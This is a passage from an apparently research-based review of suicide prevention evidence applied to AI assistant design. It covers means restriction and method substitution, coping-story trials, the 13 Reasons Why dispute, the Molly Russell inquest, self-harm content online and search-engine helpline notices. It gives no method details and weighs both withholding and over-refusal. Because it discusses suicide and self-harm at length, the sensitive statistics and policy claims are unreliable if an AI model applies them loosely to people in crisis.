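Research on restricting access to means looks at the reverse case, where a method becomes harder to use. According to *Controlling Access to Suicide Means*, people may not switch to another method because many prefer a particular one and many crises pass quickly. The review goes too far in suggesting that a crisis will not recur once someone has survived it, since the risk stays higher after an attempt. But delay gives the person a chance to get help.

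People who switch methods may still survive. *Overall, 8.5 percent of suicide acts in U.S. are fatal* (Medical Xpress, 2019) describes a study in which Andrew Conner and colleagues combined American death records with records of emergency and hospital treatment from 2007 to 2014. About one suicide act in twelve was fatal, and the proportion depended on the method. If 100 people switched from a method with a fatality rate of 50 per cent to one with a rate of 10 per cent, deaths would fall from 50 to ten even though everyone had substituted another method. Information that leads people to switch to a more lethal method could raise the number of deaths without increasing the number of attempts.

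The newest overview, *Effectiveness of suicide means restriction* (Steeg, Ledden and colleagues, 2025), covers 20 systematic reviews of 179 studies, and rates 12 of the reviews as critically low in quality. One of the better reviews, by Lim and colleagues (2021), covered 13 countries that had made a common household hazard less toxic. Suicides involving that hazard fell in all 13. Suicides by other methods rose in eight countries, fell in two and did not change in three, so substitution does happen. After bans on a different class of poison, the better studies found that overall suicide rates fell by between 7 and 45 per cent. *Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* reports that some people appear to have switched methods after such restrictions, but far too few to cancel the fall.

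Barriers at particular sites have large local effects. BMJ Group reports a 73 per cent fall in suicides at one American site in the year after a barrier was completed, and KTVU reports a further drop the following year. Local counts don't show whether people went elsewhere. A pooled analysis of seven studies in Steeg and colleagues' overview found no significant increase at other sites, but the rate ratio was 1.46 (confidence interval 0.84 to 2.54), so considerable displacement is possible.

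### Would determined people find the information anyway?

Many people object that withholding method information is futile because a determined person will find it elsewhere. Some certainly will, since search engines lead to other pages and at least one online forum publishes methods. The objection is strongest for people who plan over a long period. According to *Etiopathogenesis of Suicide*, people who die by suicide have thought about it for weeks, months or years, and impulsive attempts tend to be less lethal.

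However, someone can think about suicide for months and still decide to act within minutes. *When?*, from Harvard's Means Matter, summarises a 2001 study of people who had nearly died in a suicide attempt. Of these, 24 per cent said less than five minutes had passed between the decision and the attempt, and another 47 per cent said an hour or less, so short intervals can precede even highly dangerous attempts. Their answers depend on memory, though, and they may have understood "decision" differently. Another study, reported by ScienceAlert, found that patients fell mostly into two groups, with intervals of either less than five minutes or more than three hours. A small obstacle could matter far more to someone in the first group than to someone in the second.

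In a Hong Kong district of about 500,000 people, shops moved a product used in the new method from open shelves to locked storage, so customers had to ask an assistant for it. According to a report on a later Taiwanese trial, the change may have added only 10 to 15 minutes to a purchase, yet deaths by the method fell without clear evidence that people switched to other methods.

An assistant that declines to answer is likely to have a smaller benefit than restricting the means themselves, because another web page may be seconds away. The benefit is likely to be smallest for methods that everyone already knows. No study described here measured what happened when one source withheld information that others still offered. But an assistant can also find scattered details, resolve contradictions between them and put the result in order. Declining to do so leaves that work to the searcher, which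 restores some of the delay. Chang and colleagues cite a study of deaths by the East Asian method in England, in which more than a third of the people had obtained information about it from the internet.

### Withholding from everyone, and the cost

One argument for withholding method information whatever the user's reason for asking is that an assistant cannot check the reason. If "I am a nurse" or "this is for a novel" were enough to get the details, anyone could get them by typing those words. An assistant should withhold instructions, amounts, ways of obtaining materials and comparisons of how lethal methods are. It can still discuss suicide as a subject, including national rates, the history of prevention and the findings on substitution, without describing how to use a method.

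Most legitimate users would lose little under a rule that broad. A novelist can write a convincing scene without a working procedure, and a parent worried about a child needs advice on locking up medicines and other dangerous items, not a ranking of them. Toxicologists and coroners sometimes need the detail. They can consult professional references and poison centres, but they would lose the convenience of asking an assistant. An independent researcher without a library subscription would lose more.

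A rule applied too broadly could do patients more serious harm. *Methods of Suicide Used by People With Cancer* (2026) warns that restricting medicines for people with cancer could increase pain and anxiety or reduce their autonomy, and might even raise the risk of suicide. An assistant could cause similar harm by refusing to explain a prescription or a dangerous interaction because the medicine also appears in suicide statistics. Assistants should still give ordinary dosing and safety advice. They should immediately tell anyone who has already taken too much to call emergency services or a poison centre, even if the question looks like a request for method information.

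## Stories of people who coped, tested in trials

The term "Papageno effect" comes from a 2010 study in which Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues compared Austrian press items with suicides in the following week. Guidelines already recommended stories about coping, but only on theoretical grounds. The researchers began with 1,055 items that mentioned suicide in the country's 11 largest newspapers, then excluded those that used the word as a metaphor, reported suicide bombings or mentioned suicide only in passing.

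One coder searched the items for features listed as harmful or protective in international guidelines, and two others checked a sample. Latent class analysis, a statistical method that groups items by shared features, produced four classes. The last column of the table gives the average change in weekly suicides per 100,000 people in the region where each newspaper had most of its readers.

| Class of item | Typical content | Change in weekly suicides |
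|---|---|---|
| Suicide case | A short report of a death, often repeated | +0.03 |
| Mastery of crisis | Someone who considered suicide and did not act on it | −0.08 |
| Epidemiological facts | Research and statistics, sometimes with talk of an epidemic | +0.14 |
| Expert opinion | Prevention programmes, experts, details of support services | +0.13 |

About 9 per cent of items were in the "mastery of crisis" class, the only class followed by a fall in suicides. In a region of a million people, the fall would be less than one death a week. Membership of this class had a correlation of −0.11 with the change in suicides, so it accounts for about 1 per cent of the variation.

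Like other population studies, this one cannot show that the stories caused the fall, because nobody knows who had read them. Items printed on the same day in the same region also share a single before-and-after figure, so the study has far fewer independent observations than items, which makes its results less certain than they look. The researchers did find larger changes in suicide rates where the newspapers had more readers, but they compared only the size of the changes, not whether rates rose or fell. Weekly rates also vary more by chance in one region than across the larger remainder of the country, which could explain some of the difference.

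Suicides also rose after items that gave a support service's contact details, probably because newspapers print such details when suicide is already a local worry. Similarly, they may run hopeful stories when it is less of a worry. A later Toronto study, *Is the narrative the message?*, also found that suicides declined after coping stories, but it too relied on population figures.

### Ten minutes on a prevention website

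Between March 2014 and January 2015, a team at the Medical University of Vienna randomly assigned 161 people to browse one of three German-language suicide prevention websites for young people or, as a control, the website of the Austrian boy scouts. Each person had ten minutes. The prevention sites combined accounts from people who had come through a crisis with advice from peers and professionals. Most participants were students or people the students had brought along. Two thirds were women, and the average age was 24.5. The researchers excluded four volunteers whose answers showed severe hopelessness and offered them counselling, so the trial provides little evidence about people in acute crisis.

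The main outcome was a score for suicidal thoughts from 1 to 6, measured before browsing, straight afterwards and a week later. Participants completed a questionnaire rating how important various reasons for not dying by suicide were to them. The researchers reversed the answers, so a high score means weak reasons for living.

The researchers expected the prevention sites to lower the score across the whole group, but found no significant effect. They then split the participants at the median starting score.

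| Participants | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scorers, prevention site | 3.51 | 3.33 | 3.34 |
| Higher scorers, control site | 3.50 | 3.47 | 3.40 |
| Lower scorers, prevention site | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.77 |
| Lower scorers, control site | 2.70 | 2.67 | 2.66 |

For the higher scorers who browsed the prevention sites, the effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation) was −0.55 straight after browsing and −0.34 a week later. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. But both figures compare people with their own earlier scores, and the controls' scores fell too. Subtracting the controls' fall leaves a drop of 0.15 points immediately after browsing and 0.07 points a week later.

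Only 17 of the higher scorers saw the control site. In *Effects of media stories of hope and recovery on suicidal ideation*, Niederkrotenthaler, Till and colleagues (2022) compared the two groups of higher scorers at one week. They estimated a difference of −0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.67 to 0.40), which is compatible with a fair-sized benefit or some harm. They did find a statistically significant difference in how the groups changed over time (p = 0.03). They added the hypothesis about vulnerable people after the trial had begun, but before they analysed the data.

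Visitors to the prevention sites answered 47 per cent of five questions about suicide prevention correctly before browsing and 76 per cent afterwards, and the improvement lasted when they were tested a week later. Their attitudes to seeking professional help did not change. Their mood worsened straight after browsing (d = −0.59) but had recovered by the following week. In interviews, some participants said that figures on how common suicide is and stories from bereaved people had made them uncomfortable. An assistant that retrieves a prevention page for someone in distress could therefore start with the coping story and leave out the figures and the stories from bereaved people.

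### What the trials show together

The 2022 meta-analysis covers eight randomised trials with 2,350 participants, including the website trial. It uses the standardised mean difference, which works like Cohen's d but compares people who saw a story with people who saw something unrelated. A negative figure means the story group had fewer suicidal thoughts.

| Outcome | Participants and material | Trials | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
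|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts | More vulnerable people, personal stories | 6 | −0.22 (−0.39 to −0.04) |
| Suicidal thoughts | Everyone, personal stories | 6 | −0.06 (−0.24 to 0.11) |
| Suicidal thoughts | More vulnerable people, also messages from peers and professionals | 8 | −0.13 (−0.28 to 0.01) |
| Attitudes to help, or intention to seek it | More vulnerable people, personal stories | 4 | 0.14 (−0.15 to 0.43) |

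A difference of −0.22 means that if one vulnerable person who read a story and one who did not were picked at random, the one who read it would have the lower score about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the stories had no effect. On the six-point scale that most of the trials used, the benefit is between a tenth and a quarter of a point.

Even this finding is best treated as provisional. The reviewers had planned to report results by level of vulnerability, but they decided to make vulnerable people the main analysis only after registering that plan. People often counted as "vulnerable" just for scoring above the median in a sample of the general public. Members of the review team had also conducted all eight trials, six in Austria and two in Australia, although outside researchers assessed the trials for bias and rated none at high risk.

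The meta-analysis also describes the benefit as lasting up to four weeks, but only one of the six trials of personal stories followed people for that long, and three measured suicidal thoughts only straight after people had read or watched the story. The four-week trial tested *Man Up*, a three-hour television documentary about men who had lived through suicidal crises, and the difference in suicidal thoughts among the more vulnerable men was −0.02. *Effectiveness and gender-tailoring of suicide prevention interventions for men* lists *Man Up* among five interventions that did not reduce suicidal thoughts in randomised trials. The documentary did make men more willing to seek help, which was its main subject.

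It seems to matter who tells the story. One trial tested two versions of an article, one in which a doctor described coming through their own suicidal crisis and one in which a doctor described a patient's recovery. Vulnerable readers of the first version had an average score of 2.81, compared with 3.02 in the control group. Based on the pooled figures, the average for the second version was about 3.05, which is no benefit. *The impact of educative news articles about suicide prevention*, by Till, Tran and Niederkrotenthaler, tested expert interviews that included no personal story, and the meta-analysis estimates the effect among vulnerable readers at 0.08 (−0.34 to 0.51). These groups are small, but the results suggest that an AI summary might lose the benefit of a first-person account by turning it into general advice.

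*Effects of suicide awareness materials on individuals with recent suicidal ideation* (Niederkrotenthaler and Till, 2019) is the trial closest to an assistant's situation, because all 266 adults in it had thought about suicide or attempted it in the past year. The trial assigned them to read a first-person account of recovery, an interview with an expert or, as the control, an article about a local campaign. The control article also carried the crisis line's contact details, so the comparison shows what a story adds to a helpline notice. A week later, suicide risk was slightly lower among those who had read the first-person account than among the controls (d = −0.18), and the difference was a little larger for people with a recent attempt (−0.23).

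Fewer than half of the participants completed the trial. Among people with a recent attempt, the meta-analysis had one-week scores for only six readers of the first-person account and 15 controls. These numbers are far too small to show that the story is safe for this group, though the results show no sign of harm.

Recent studies have used social media posts and films. *Social Media Influencers and the Papageno Effect* (2025) describes an experiment with influencers' posts about hope and recovery. Suicidal thoughts fell in a general-population sample, and fell more among people with higher initial scores. The posts also increased people's intention to seek help, which the pooled trials had not clearly shown. In *A “Papageno” Story Interview Suicide Prevention Intervention for Young Adults*, Harness, Gardner and colleagues (2025) filmed young adults talking about how they had overcome suicidal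 crises and showed the films to others who had had suicidal thoughts in the past month. Their pilot had no control group and mainly measured whether viewers found the films acceptable, so it cannot show an effect on suicidal thoughts.

These stories may help partly by making people feel less alone. In *User-Reported Mechanisms of Change on a Suicide Prevention Website*, 38 per cent of respondents reported fewer suicidal thoughts after visiting a prevention site, and "I felt less alone" was among the three most common reasons they gave for finding it helpful. The study had no control group, so some of that improvement may have happened without the site.

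### A song and a television series

None of these trials was large enough to measure suicides. Researchers could study deaths after the release of two popular works in 2017, though without random assignment. In April of that year, the American rapper Logic released “1-800-273-8255,” a song named after the phone number of the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. The song is about a caller who no longer wants to live, and in the video his recovery begins with the call. The line's number is now 988, according to SPRC's *Association of the Song “1-800-273-8255” with Lifeline Calls and Suicides*.

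Niederkrotenthaler, Tran and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Logic's hip hop song "1-800-273-8255" with Lifeline calls and suicides*, used Twitter posts to identify the 34 days when the song had most attention, around its release and two televised awards shows. Over those days, the Lifeline received 9,915 more calls than expected, a rise of 6.9 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 4.6 to 9.2). There were 245 fewer suicides than expected, a fall of 5.5 per cent (0.8 to 10.1).

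The evidence on calls is fairly strong, because calls rose after each of the three events and rose most after the awards show that drew the most attention. The evidence on deaths is weaker. Suicides did not fall significantly after any single event. The fall was significant when the researchers combined the three events, as they had planned, but not when they added two smaller peaks of attention. The extra calls are also unlikely to explain the whole fall, because about one in every 40 would have had to prevent a death within weeks. That is implausibly many, given Litman's estimate of how few people at high risk die by suicide even over a couple of years. The song might have helped people who never called, or the true fall might be smaller than 245.

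*13 Reasons Why*, a Netflix series released on 31 March 2017, is about the suicide of a 17-year-old girl. Mental health organisations objected that it showed her death explicitly, made seeking help look futile and implied that a suicide could help other people. Netflix later removed the scene of her death. According to the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2020), Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues estimated that 195 additional young people had died by suicide after the release. The rise was among boys aged 10 to 17.

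Daniel Romer, the centre's research director, disputed this in *Reanalysis of the Bridge et al. study of suicide* (2020). He argued that imitation of a female character should show up more in girls, and that suicide among boys was already rising steeply. After he allowed for that trend, the April increase in boys was no larger than March's, before anyone could watch the series, and he found no effect in later months. Girls showed a small increase in April that could have been due to chance. Bridge, Greenhouse and colleagues replied in *Formal Comment* (2020) that his study broke core principles of reanalysis, but Romer stood by his analysis.

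The March increase counts against the claim that the series caused the deaths. Trailers and advance publicity might explain a little of it, but they are unlikely to have had as much influence as the series itself. The sex difference is weaker evidence against an effect, since boys may identify with a girl's troubles. *Determining the effects of films with suicidal content* (2015), a laboratory study, found that suicidal tendencies rose in more vulnerable viewers, particularly those who identified with a character who died by suicide.

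*Systematic review and meta-analyses of suicidal outcomes following fictional portrayals of suicide* (Niederkrotenthaler, Kirchner and colleagues, 2021) found 12 studies of fiction on television and in film. Only two of the six that counted deaths were good enough for the main analysis. Both were about *13 Reasons Why*, one in the United States and one in Canada, and their combined estimate was an 18 per cent increase in suicides among young people (confidence interval 9 to 27 per cent). For attempts, the estimate was a 33 per cent increase (confidence interval from a 16 per cent fall to a 109 per cent rise). That estimate combines data on the British hospital drama with data from one American children's hospital after *13 Reasons Why*. The reviewers also found signs that studies of suicide with null results had gone unpublished.

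The 18 per cent is therefore an estimate for one series, not for fiction in general. Two of the reviewers had led the two studies behind it. The studies adjusted for long-term trends, which answers part of Romer's criticism. They also treated March, the month before the release, as a separate period so that advance publicity wouldn't distort the comparison. But if March was high for some unrelated reason, leaving it out lowers the baseline and makes the rise look larger. An effect on young viewers is plausible, but its size is very uncertain.

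### Should an assistant look for these stories?

An assistant that ranks pages only by relevance will rarely find a coping story, because the press covers deaths far more than recoveries. A young man interviewed for *Young adult perspectives on media content related to suicide in South India* had never seen even a short newspaper paragraph about someone who overcame suicidal thoughts. Designers who want an assistant to offer such stories will have to make it search for them specifically.

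The case for linking to a recovery story is strongest when a person mentions suicidal thoughts of their own or asks how others got through a crisis. The expected benefit is small, but adding one good link has little downside. Someone in immediate danger needs crisis contacts and emergency help first. A student who asks for a national suicide rate doesn't need a recovery story, and the pooled trials showed no clear effect on readers in general. When a query gives no sign of who is asking, as with the singer's name typed alongside the word "suicide", an optional link below the answer seems reasonable.

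The stories in the meta-analysis were about suicidal thoughts and left out fatal and near-fatal acts, while many recovery stories on the web describe an attempt in detail. An assistant should look for first-person accounts that focus on what helped, and check the whole page before linking to it. Participants in the trials read about 500 words, watched a video or browsed for ten minutes. A two-sentence paraphrase might help less, so the assistant should briefly describe the story and link to the original. No trial in the meta-analysis combined a coping story with method information, so adding a hopeful link does not justify leaving a method in the answer.

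## Molly Russell and the studies of online exposure

In the trials of coping stories, researchers chose what people read, whereas on social media ranking algorithms select much of what people see. In 2022 a British coroner had to decide whether material selected this way had contributed to the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from north London, in November 2017. She had been doing well at school and was keen on the performing arts, but she had also developed a depressive illness.

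The coroner, Andrew Walker, set out his findings in a *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, which coroners send to organisations that could help prevent similar deaths. He concluded that Molly died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of on-line content". The platforms' algorithms had produced "binge periods" of images, video clips and text, some of which she had not requested. Some of the material romanticised self-harm, and some discouraged talking to people who might have helped. Some portrayed suicide as the inevitable result of a condition from which nobody recovers. Researchers in Toronto had linked the same portrayal in press reports to rises in suicide.

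Walker thought it likely that this material had harmed Molly's mental health and contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". This is a low threshold, which means the content made a real difference but need not have been the main cause. Walker also named her illness and her age. His finding concerns only Molly and gives no estimate of how often such content harms other people.

RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported from the inquest that Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 Instagram posts in the six months before her death. Of these, 2,100 (about 13 per cent) concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, an average of 11 or 12 a day. The count excludes posts that she saw and scrolled past, and it does not distinguish posts the algorithm recommended from posts she looked for.

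The companies disagreed about whether the material was safe. *Molly Russell's family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), published by the family's solicitors, Leigh Day, reports that a Pinterest executive admitted the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Meta's head of health and wellbeing defended most of what Molly had seen on Instagram but conceded that two posts shown in court broke the platform's rules. Walker was concerned about the stream as a whole, which normalised Molly's condition without "any counterbalance of normality". This is another reason to check an assistant's finished answer as well as its sources, since the answer could be relentlessly bleak even if every page passed.

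### Does the content cause the harm?

Arendt, Scherr and Romer (2019), in *Effects of exposure to self-harm on social media*, surveyed 729 Americans aged 18 to 29 in May 2018 and again a month later. (Romer also disputed the findings on *13 Reasons Why*.) People who had seen self-harm on Instagram by the first survey were more likely to report harming themselves in the second, and had more suicidal thoughts and a higher risk of suicide. The analysis controlled for self-harm reported in the first survey.

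The main difficulty is reverse causation, because distress may lead people to such content. Surveying people twice helps, since self-harm in June cannot have caused what someone saw in May. But someone who had not yet self-harmed in May, and whose mood was already worsening, might have seen more of these posts and also been more likely to self-harm by June, even if the posts had no effect.

Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Self-harm Images on Instagram Associated with Subsequent Self-harm in Viewers*, a summary from the institute where Romer works, reports that 43 per cent of the survey's participants had seen such a post, and that 80 per cent of those had come across it by accident. Even accidental exposure can depend on a person's state of mind, because what appears on a social media feed is rarely random. The algorithm selects posts partly from what the user has looked at before, so someone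 who lingers over sad posts will see more of them without looking for them.

Of those who had seen self-harm posts, about 100 people (32 per cent) said they had done the same or something very similar as a result. People can be wrong about why they did something, but that many reports are hard to dismiss. The researchers recruited through internet gaming sites and told people that the survey was partly about suicide, which may have attracted those already concerned with it. Over 80 per cent of the participants were women. Arendt, Scherr and Romer conclude that exposure can lead to contagion in vulnerable users. In the institute's summary, Romer says that the posts reach vulnerable young people and may play a role, which is more cautious and fits the evidence better.

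The share of people who report copying what they saw online depends heavily on who answers the survey. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* surveyed more than 5,000 people, nearly all of whom had self-harmed. About three quarters of those with a history of self-harm said they had copied something they saw online, and a similar share said they had harmed themselves more severely because of it. *How do Australian social media users experience self-harm and suicide-related content* surveyed 3,549 people nationally in early 2024. Only a minority of those exposed reported self-harm as a result, although most said their mood had worsened. Neither survey's figures can be applied to users of AI assistants.

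The larger survey is more useful on how people come across the content and how it affects them. Some 83 per cent of respondents had seen self-harm content that they had not searched for, and more than two thirds were between 11 and 14 when they first saw any on social media. Just over half said its effect depended on how they were feeling at the time. About a third said it worsened their mood, and hardly any said it improved it. Unsought exposure still seems to be common among children. In *Children's exposure to suicide, self-harm, depression and eating disorder content* (2025), the Molly Rose Foundation, the charity that Molly's family founded, asked children about six platforms and found that some were seeing harmful content repeatedly.

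Systematic reviews have not settled whether viewing self-harm content online causes self-harm. *Viewing self‐harm images on the internet and social media* (2023) notes that visits to self-harm and suicide-related sites are associated with more self-harm and stronger suicidal intent, but that association could run in either direction. *Suicide and self-harm content on Instagram* found that most researchers feared contagion, but the studies that described posts were not designed to test for it. One researcher, Shanahan, thought the posts were mostly mild expressions of distress and warned against too much anxiety about them.

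*Characteristics of Suicidal Patients Who Engaged in Suicide-Related Internet Use* reports a British survey of patients who had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Of those who had gone online about suicide, 35 per cent had suicidal thoughts every day or almost every day, compared with 18 per cent of the others. A single survey cannot show whether the frequent thoughts or the internet use came first. The patients who went online were also more likely to have told someone about their thoughts (88 per cent against 73 per cent), so searching had not generally replaced talking.

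Pictures of self-harm may matter more than text about it. Jacob, Evans and Scourfield (2017), in *The influence of online images on self-harm*, interviewed 21 young people in Wales who had self-harmed. They gave images as their main reason for using the internet in connection with self-harm, and some described a physical reaction to them. *Impact of Web-Based Sharing and Viewing of Self-Harm–Related Videos and Photographs* offers a possible explanation: most young people who self-injure report vivid mental images when the urge is strong. An assistant that answers a self-harm query in text, without pictures, therefore has one advantage over a page of search results.

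### Experiments with browsing and mood

Experimenters can avoid the problem of reverse causation by choosing what people read. Kelly and Sharot (2024) did this with ordinary web pages and ordinary adults in four studies, reported in *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health*.

The first two studies were observational. Participants browsed for 20 minutes a day for five days in one and for a single half-hour in the other, and shared their browsing histories. Software scored the text of each page by how many positive and negative words it contained. People who browsed more negative pages had more symptoms of poor mental health, but the correlations were only 0.13 and 0.14, so browsing accounted for less than 2 per cent of the differences in symptoms between people. Participants who started in a worse mood chose more negative pages, and reading more negative pages predicted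 a worse mood afterwards, even when the analysis allowed for starting mood.

In the third study, Kelly and Sharot assigned 102 people to read either two very negative pages or two neutral ones. The negative group's mood was clearly worse afterwards. Which pages people read accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation in mood left after allowing for earlier mood, age and gender. Everyone then browsed freely for ten minutes. The pages the negative group chose had an average negative score of 0.034, compared with 0.026 for the neutral group, a small to medium difference (d = 0.44).

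Kelly and Sharot describe this as a loop in which negative pages lower people's mood and low mood leads them to more negative pages. It is well supported that negative pages lower mood, at least for a few minutes. It is less certain that low mood leads people to negative pages, because people who had just read about something grim may have looked up more about it out of interest, whatever their mood. To separate the effect of mood from that of interest, the experiment would need to lower mood without using web pages. The experiment also did not measure suicidal thoughts or any effect lasting beyond the session.

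The fourth study is the closest to what an assistant does. Participants saw three real Google results for a common query in random order, one leading to a positive page, one to a neutral page and one to a negative page. They chose one and read the page for 90 seconds. For 55 of the 109 participants, each result carried a label showing whether the page tended to make people feel better or worse. These participants chose fewer negative pages than those without labels, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.043). They also chose more positive pages, but that difference just missed significance (p = 0.052).

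A follow-up measured mood in 200 new participants, all of whom saw labels. They chose positive pages 48 per cent of the time and negative pages 24 per cent, and felt better after the positive ones. Kelly and Sharot say that labels improved people's mood, but the follow-up had no unlabelled group for comparison. People whose mood improved during the session might have chosen more positive pages as a result, and labelling a page as one that improves mood could affect how people rate their mood afterwards.

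Results for the same query differed so much in tone that an assistant has a real choice of which pages to summarise, even when all of them are relevant. But it should not sort the results of self-harm queries by counting negative words, because that method, which Kelly and Sharot used, ignores context. A coping story that describes a good deal of despair before the recovery could score badly, while a page that glorifies suicide could score well. Kelly and Sharot also warn against relying on mood alone, because someone looking up smoking and cancer may need to read something unpleasant. Their browser tool therefore also rates how useful a page is for taking action and how much it adds to the reader's knowledge.

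### How people search when they are suicidal

Participants in these experiments were members of the public searching for everyday topics. People in crisis search differently, and their searches change as their condition changes. Biddle, Derges and colleagues (2018), in *Using the internet for suicide-related purposes*, interviewed 13 young adults from a long-running British cohort study and 20 patients who had come to hospital after harming themselves. The interviews took place between 2014 and 2016 and mostly lasted one to two hours.

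The young adults were mostly ambivalent about suicide. They typed "suicide" or a sentence about their feelings, clicked on the first results and followed links. Many wanted to understand what they felt and find people like themselves. About three quarters had looked for help, but they moved easily between support, accounts of other people's distress and information about methods, and often could not remember how they had reached a page. One described following the "related questions" under each answer on a question-and-answer site. An assistant that suggests follow-up questions could lead someone along in the same way, so its designer should check those suggestions as carefully as the answer.

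Three quarters of the hospital patients had searched in order to plan an attempt. Their searches became more specific as their intent grew, and only four of the 20 reported searching for the word "suicide" alone. A classifier that looks mainly for that word would flag the young adult browsing without a clear purpose and could miss the person in greater danger. An assistant has one advantage over a search box, which is that it can detect when the questions in a conversation are becoming more specific.

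These patients also came to distrust forums and personal accounts and preferred sources they considered factual, including medical and general reference sites. Ranking pages by reputation doesn't help here, just as it doesn't help with a respected newspaper's account of a death, so the designer has to make the assistant withhold the dangerous detail itself.

The two groups reacted differently to pages that appeared to promote suicide but turned out to be prevention pages. One young adult found the plea on such a page kind, put the phone down and went to sleep. A hospital patient who wanted facts, not support, was annoyed. Age might explain part of the difference between the groups, but individuals also described moving from one way of searching to the other as they got worse, and back as they recovered.

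### Why people left prevention pages

Biddle, Derges and colleagues (2020), in *Online help for people with suicidal thoughts*, added 20 adults who had answered a survey by Samaritans. Of the 53 people in the combined group, 34 described a suicide attempt. All but two had seen suicide-related help content online, so the problem was seldom finding it. Many thought well of the same organisations' pages on depression or diagnosis, but when they were suicidal, the help pages seemed impersonal and covered things they already knew. One participant said contacting one site was "like talking to a scarecrow".

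Their most common complaint was that the pages mainly sent them elsewhere, usually to a doctor or a helpline. Some had already tried both. Others had gone online because they could not face speaking aloud, had no privacy at home or were awake at night when the surgery was closed. Being told to see a doctor could make it seem that there was nothing left to try. Sometimes people felt more hopeless as a result and then searched for information about methods.

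They wanted immediate help on the screen they were already looking at. Their suggestions included live chat with a trained person, moderated forums, stories from people who had recovered, and practical tools such as a crisis plan. Several had found help of this kind and benefited from it. A small number defended the lists of services. One found it reassuring to know that help existed, and several had gone on to contact a service.

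When suicidal feelings were strongest, most participants ignored every kind of help because they had already made up their minds. They were more receptive before that point and after an attempt. An assistant therefore has its best chance to help early, while someone is still asking vague questions about how they feel. If it waits for an explicit statement of intent, it will often respond too late.

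These are accounts of what people wanted, and nobody tested whether prevention pages designed to match would reduce suicidal behaviour. Most of the participants had long histories of mental health problems, so they already knew about crisis lines. Someone in a first crisis may never have heard of them. Britain has also gained a text service and some live chat since the interviews. Biddle and colleagues note that some participants wanted a solution that no website could provide.

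There is still good reason to change how an assistant presents help, because the changes have little downside. The assistant can keep the crisis number and add a text or chat service for people who cannot talk. It can acknowledge that the person may have tried these before, and suggest one thing to do immediately, such as moving away from anything dangerous or starting a crisis plan. An answer that gives only a telephone number repeats what these participants found least useful, but emergency help still comes first for anyone in immediate danger.

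### Peer support and the #chatsafe guidelines

More than half of the young adults had written about their feelings online or talked to others who felt the same. One described a chatroom as "a nice little comfort blanket" and said it made her feel less alone. Feeling less alone was also among the most common reasons people gave for finding a prevention site helpful. The Australian survey found that many people, especially the young, used social media to seek support. When Instagram banned graphic images of self-harm in 2019, it still allowed pictures of healed scars. Its head, Adam Mosseri, said that removing those as well might isolate people in distress.

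The same conversations could turn harmful. Another participant started an anonymous page of quotations, began posting images of self-harm as her audience grew, and found the attention addictive. Friends in a forum might offer comfort and then trade information about methods. A filter that keeps or drops whole pages can't separate the two. Linking to forums with trained moderators is safer than quoting individual posts, because a moderator can step in when a conversation becomes harmful.

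*The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely* (Robinson, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes how an Australian team produced guidelines for teenagers talking to one another, whom the guidelines for journalists were not written for. The team used the Delphi method, in which a panel rates possible recommendations over several rounds until enough of its members agree, and young people took part. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) revised the guidelines in the same way. They help young people to use safe language about suicide and self-harm, to recognise and report harmful posts, and to respond to someone who is struggling. A social media campaign spreads the advice. Agreement among experts shows that they consider the advice sensible, but not that it prevents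 harm.

Two evaluations compared young people before and after they saw the campaign. One followed 189 people aged 16 to 25. In the other, 266 people who had been exposed to a suicide or knew of an attempt in the past two years received six pieces of content over six weeks. Participants became more willing to step in when someone seemed suicidal and more confident about it. Neither study had a control group, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the same questions repeatedly or from knowing what the researchers hoped to see.

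*Testing the Impact of the #chatsafe Intervention* describes a randomised trial meant to address this. The plan was to assign 400 people aged 16 to 25 to two equal groups and assess them at the start, after eight weeks and four weeks after that. The main questions concern safety and confidence when communicating about suicide, so even a good result would not show an effect on suicidal behaviour.

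*The #chatsafe Youth Participation Model* (La Sala, Carrotte and colleagues, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the researchers were still preparing the trial's results for publication. It also describes nine workshops where 107 young people learned the guidelines and designed new posts. Confidence rose among the 87 who completed both surveys, but this study also had no control group. Two Instagram campaigns based on the participants' ideas reached 950,000 and 818,000 young people, but reach does not measure what those people did next.

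La Sala and colleagues call the campaign effective, which is a reasonable description of its effect on confidence but too strong a claim about suicide prevention. An assistant could still use the guidelines when someone asks how to answer a friend who has posted about wanting to die. It could help the person write a short, direct message that asks about suicide without judgement, and encourage them to involve a trusted adult or a crisis service. If the post suggests the friend is in immediate danger, the answer should begin with advice to call emergency services.

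## Helpline notices on Google and Bing

Many people in the British interviews complained that prevention pages mainly gave them a number to call. Search engines have done much the same for self-harm queries since 2010, when Google began showing a crisis line's number above its results.

According to Google's *Helping you find emergency information when you need it* (2010), the idea began with an American mother who had struggled to find the poison control number after her daughter swallowed something. Google added that number to its results, and employees who had been affected by suicide proposed a similar notice for a crisis line. The crisis line notice went live in the United States on 31 March, as Stansbury reported in *Suicide query prompts Google to offer hotline number* (2010). In November, Google extended its emergency notices to 13 more countries, including the United Kingdom, where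 Samaritans (2010) announced that its number would appear. Google has since changed the American notice to the 988 line and added chat.

Google chose which searches would trigger the notice after contacting the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline. According to *Google 'Suicide' Search Feature Offers Lifeline* (Heussner, 2010), a spokesman said the company had tried to pick searches that suggested an immediate crisis and leave out general ones. In the first days, "I want to die" brought up the number but "I want to end my life" did not. A fixed list misses any wording that nobody thought to include. Showing the notice for every query that contains "suicide" would reach more people in crisis, but it would also appear for searches like "political suicide".

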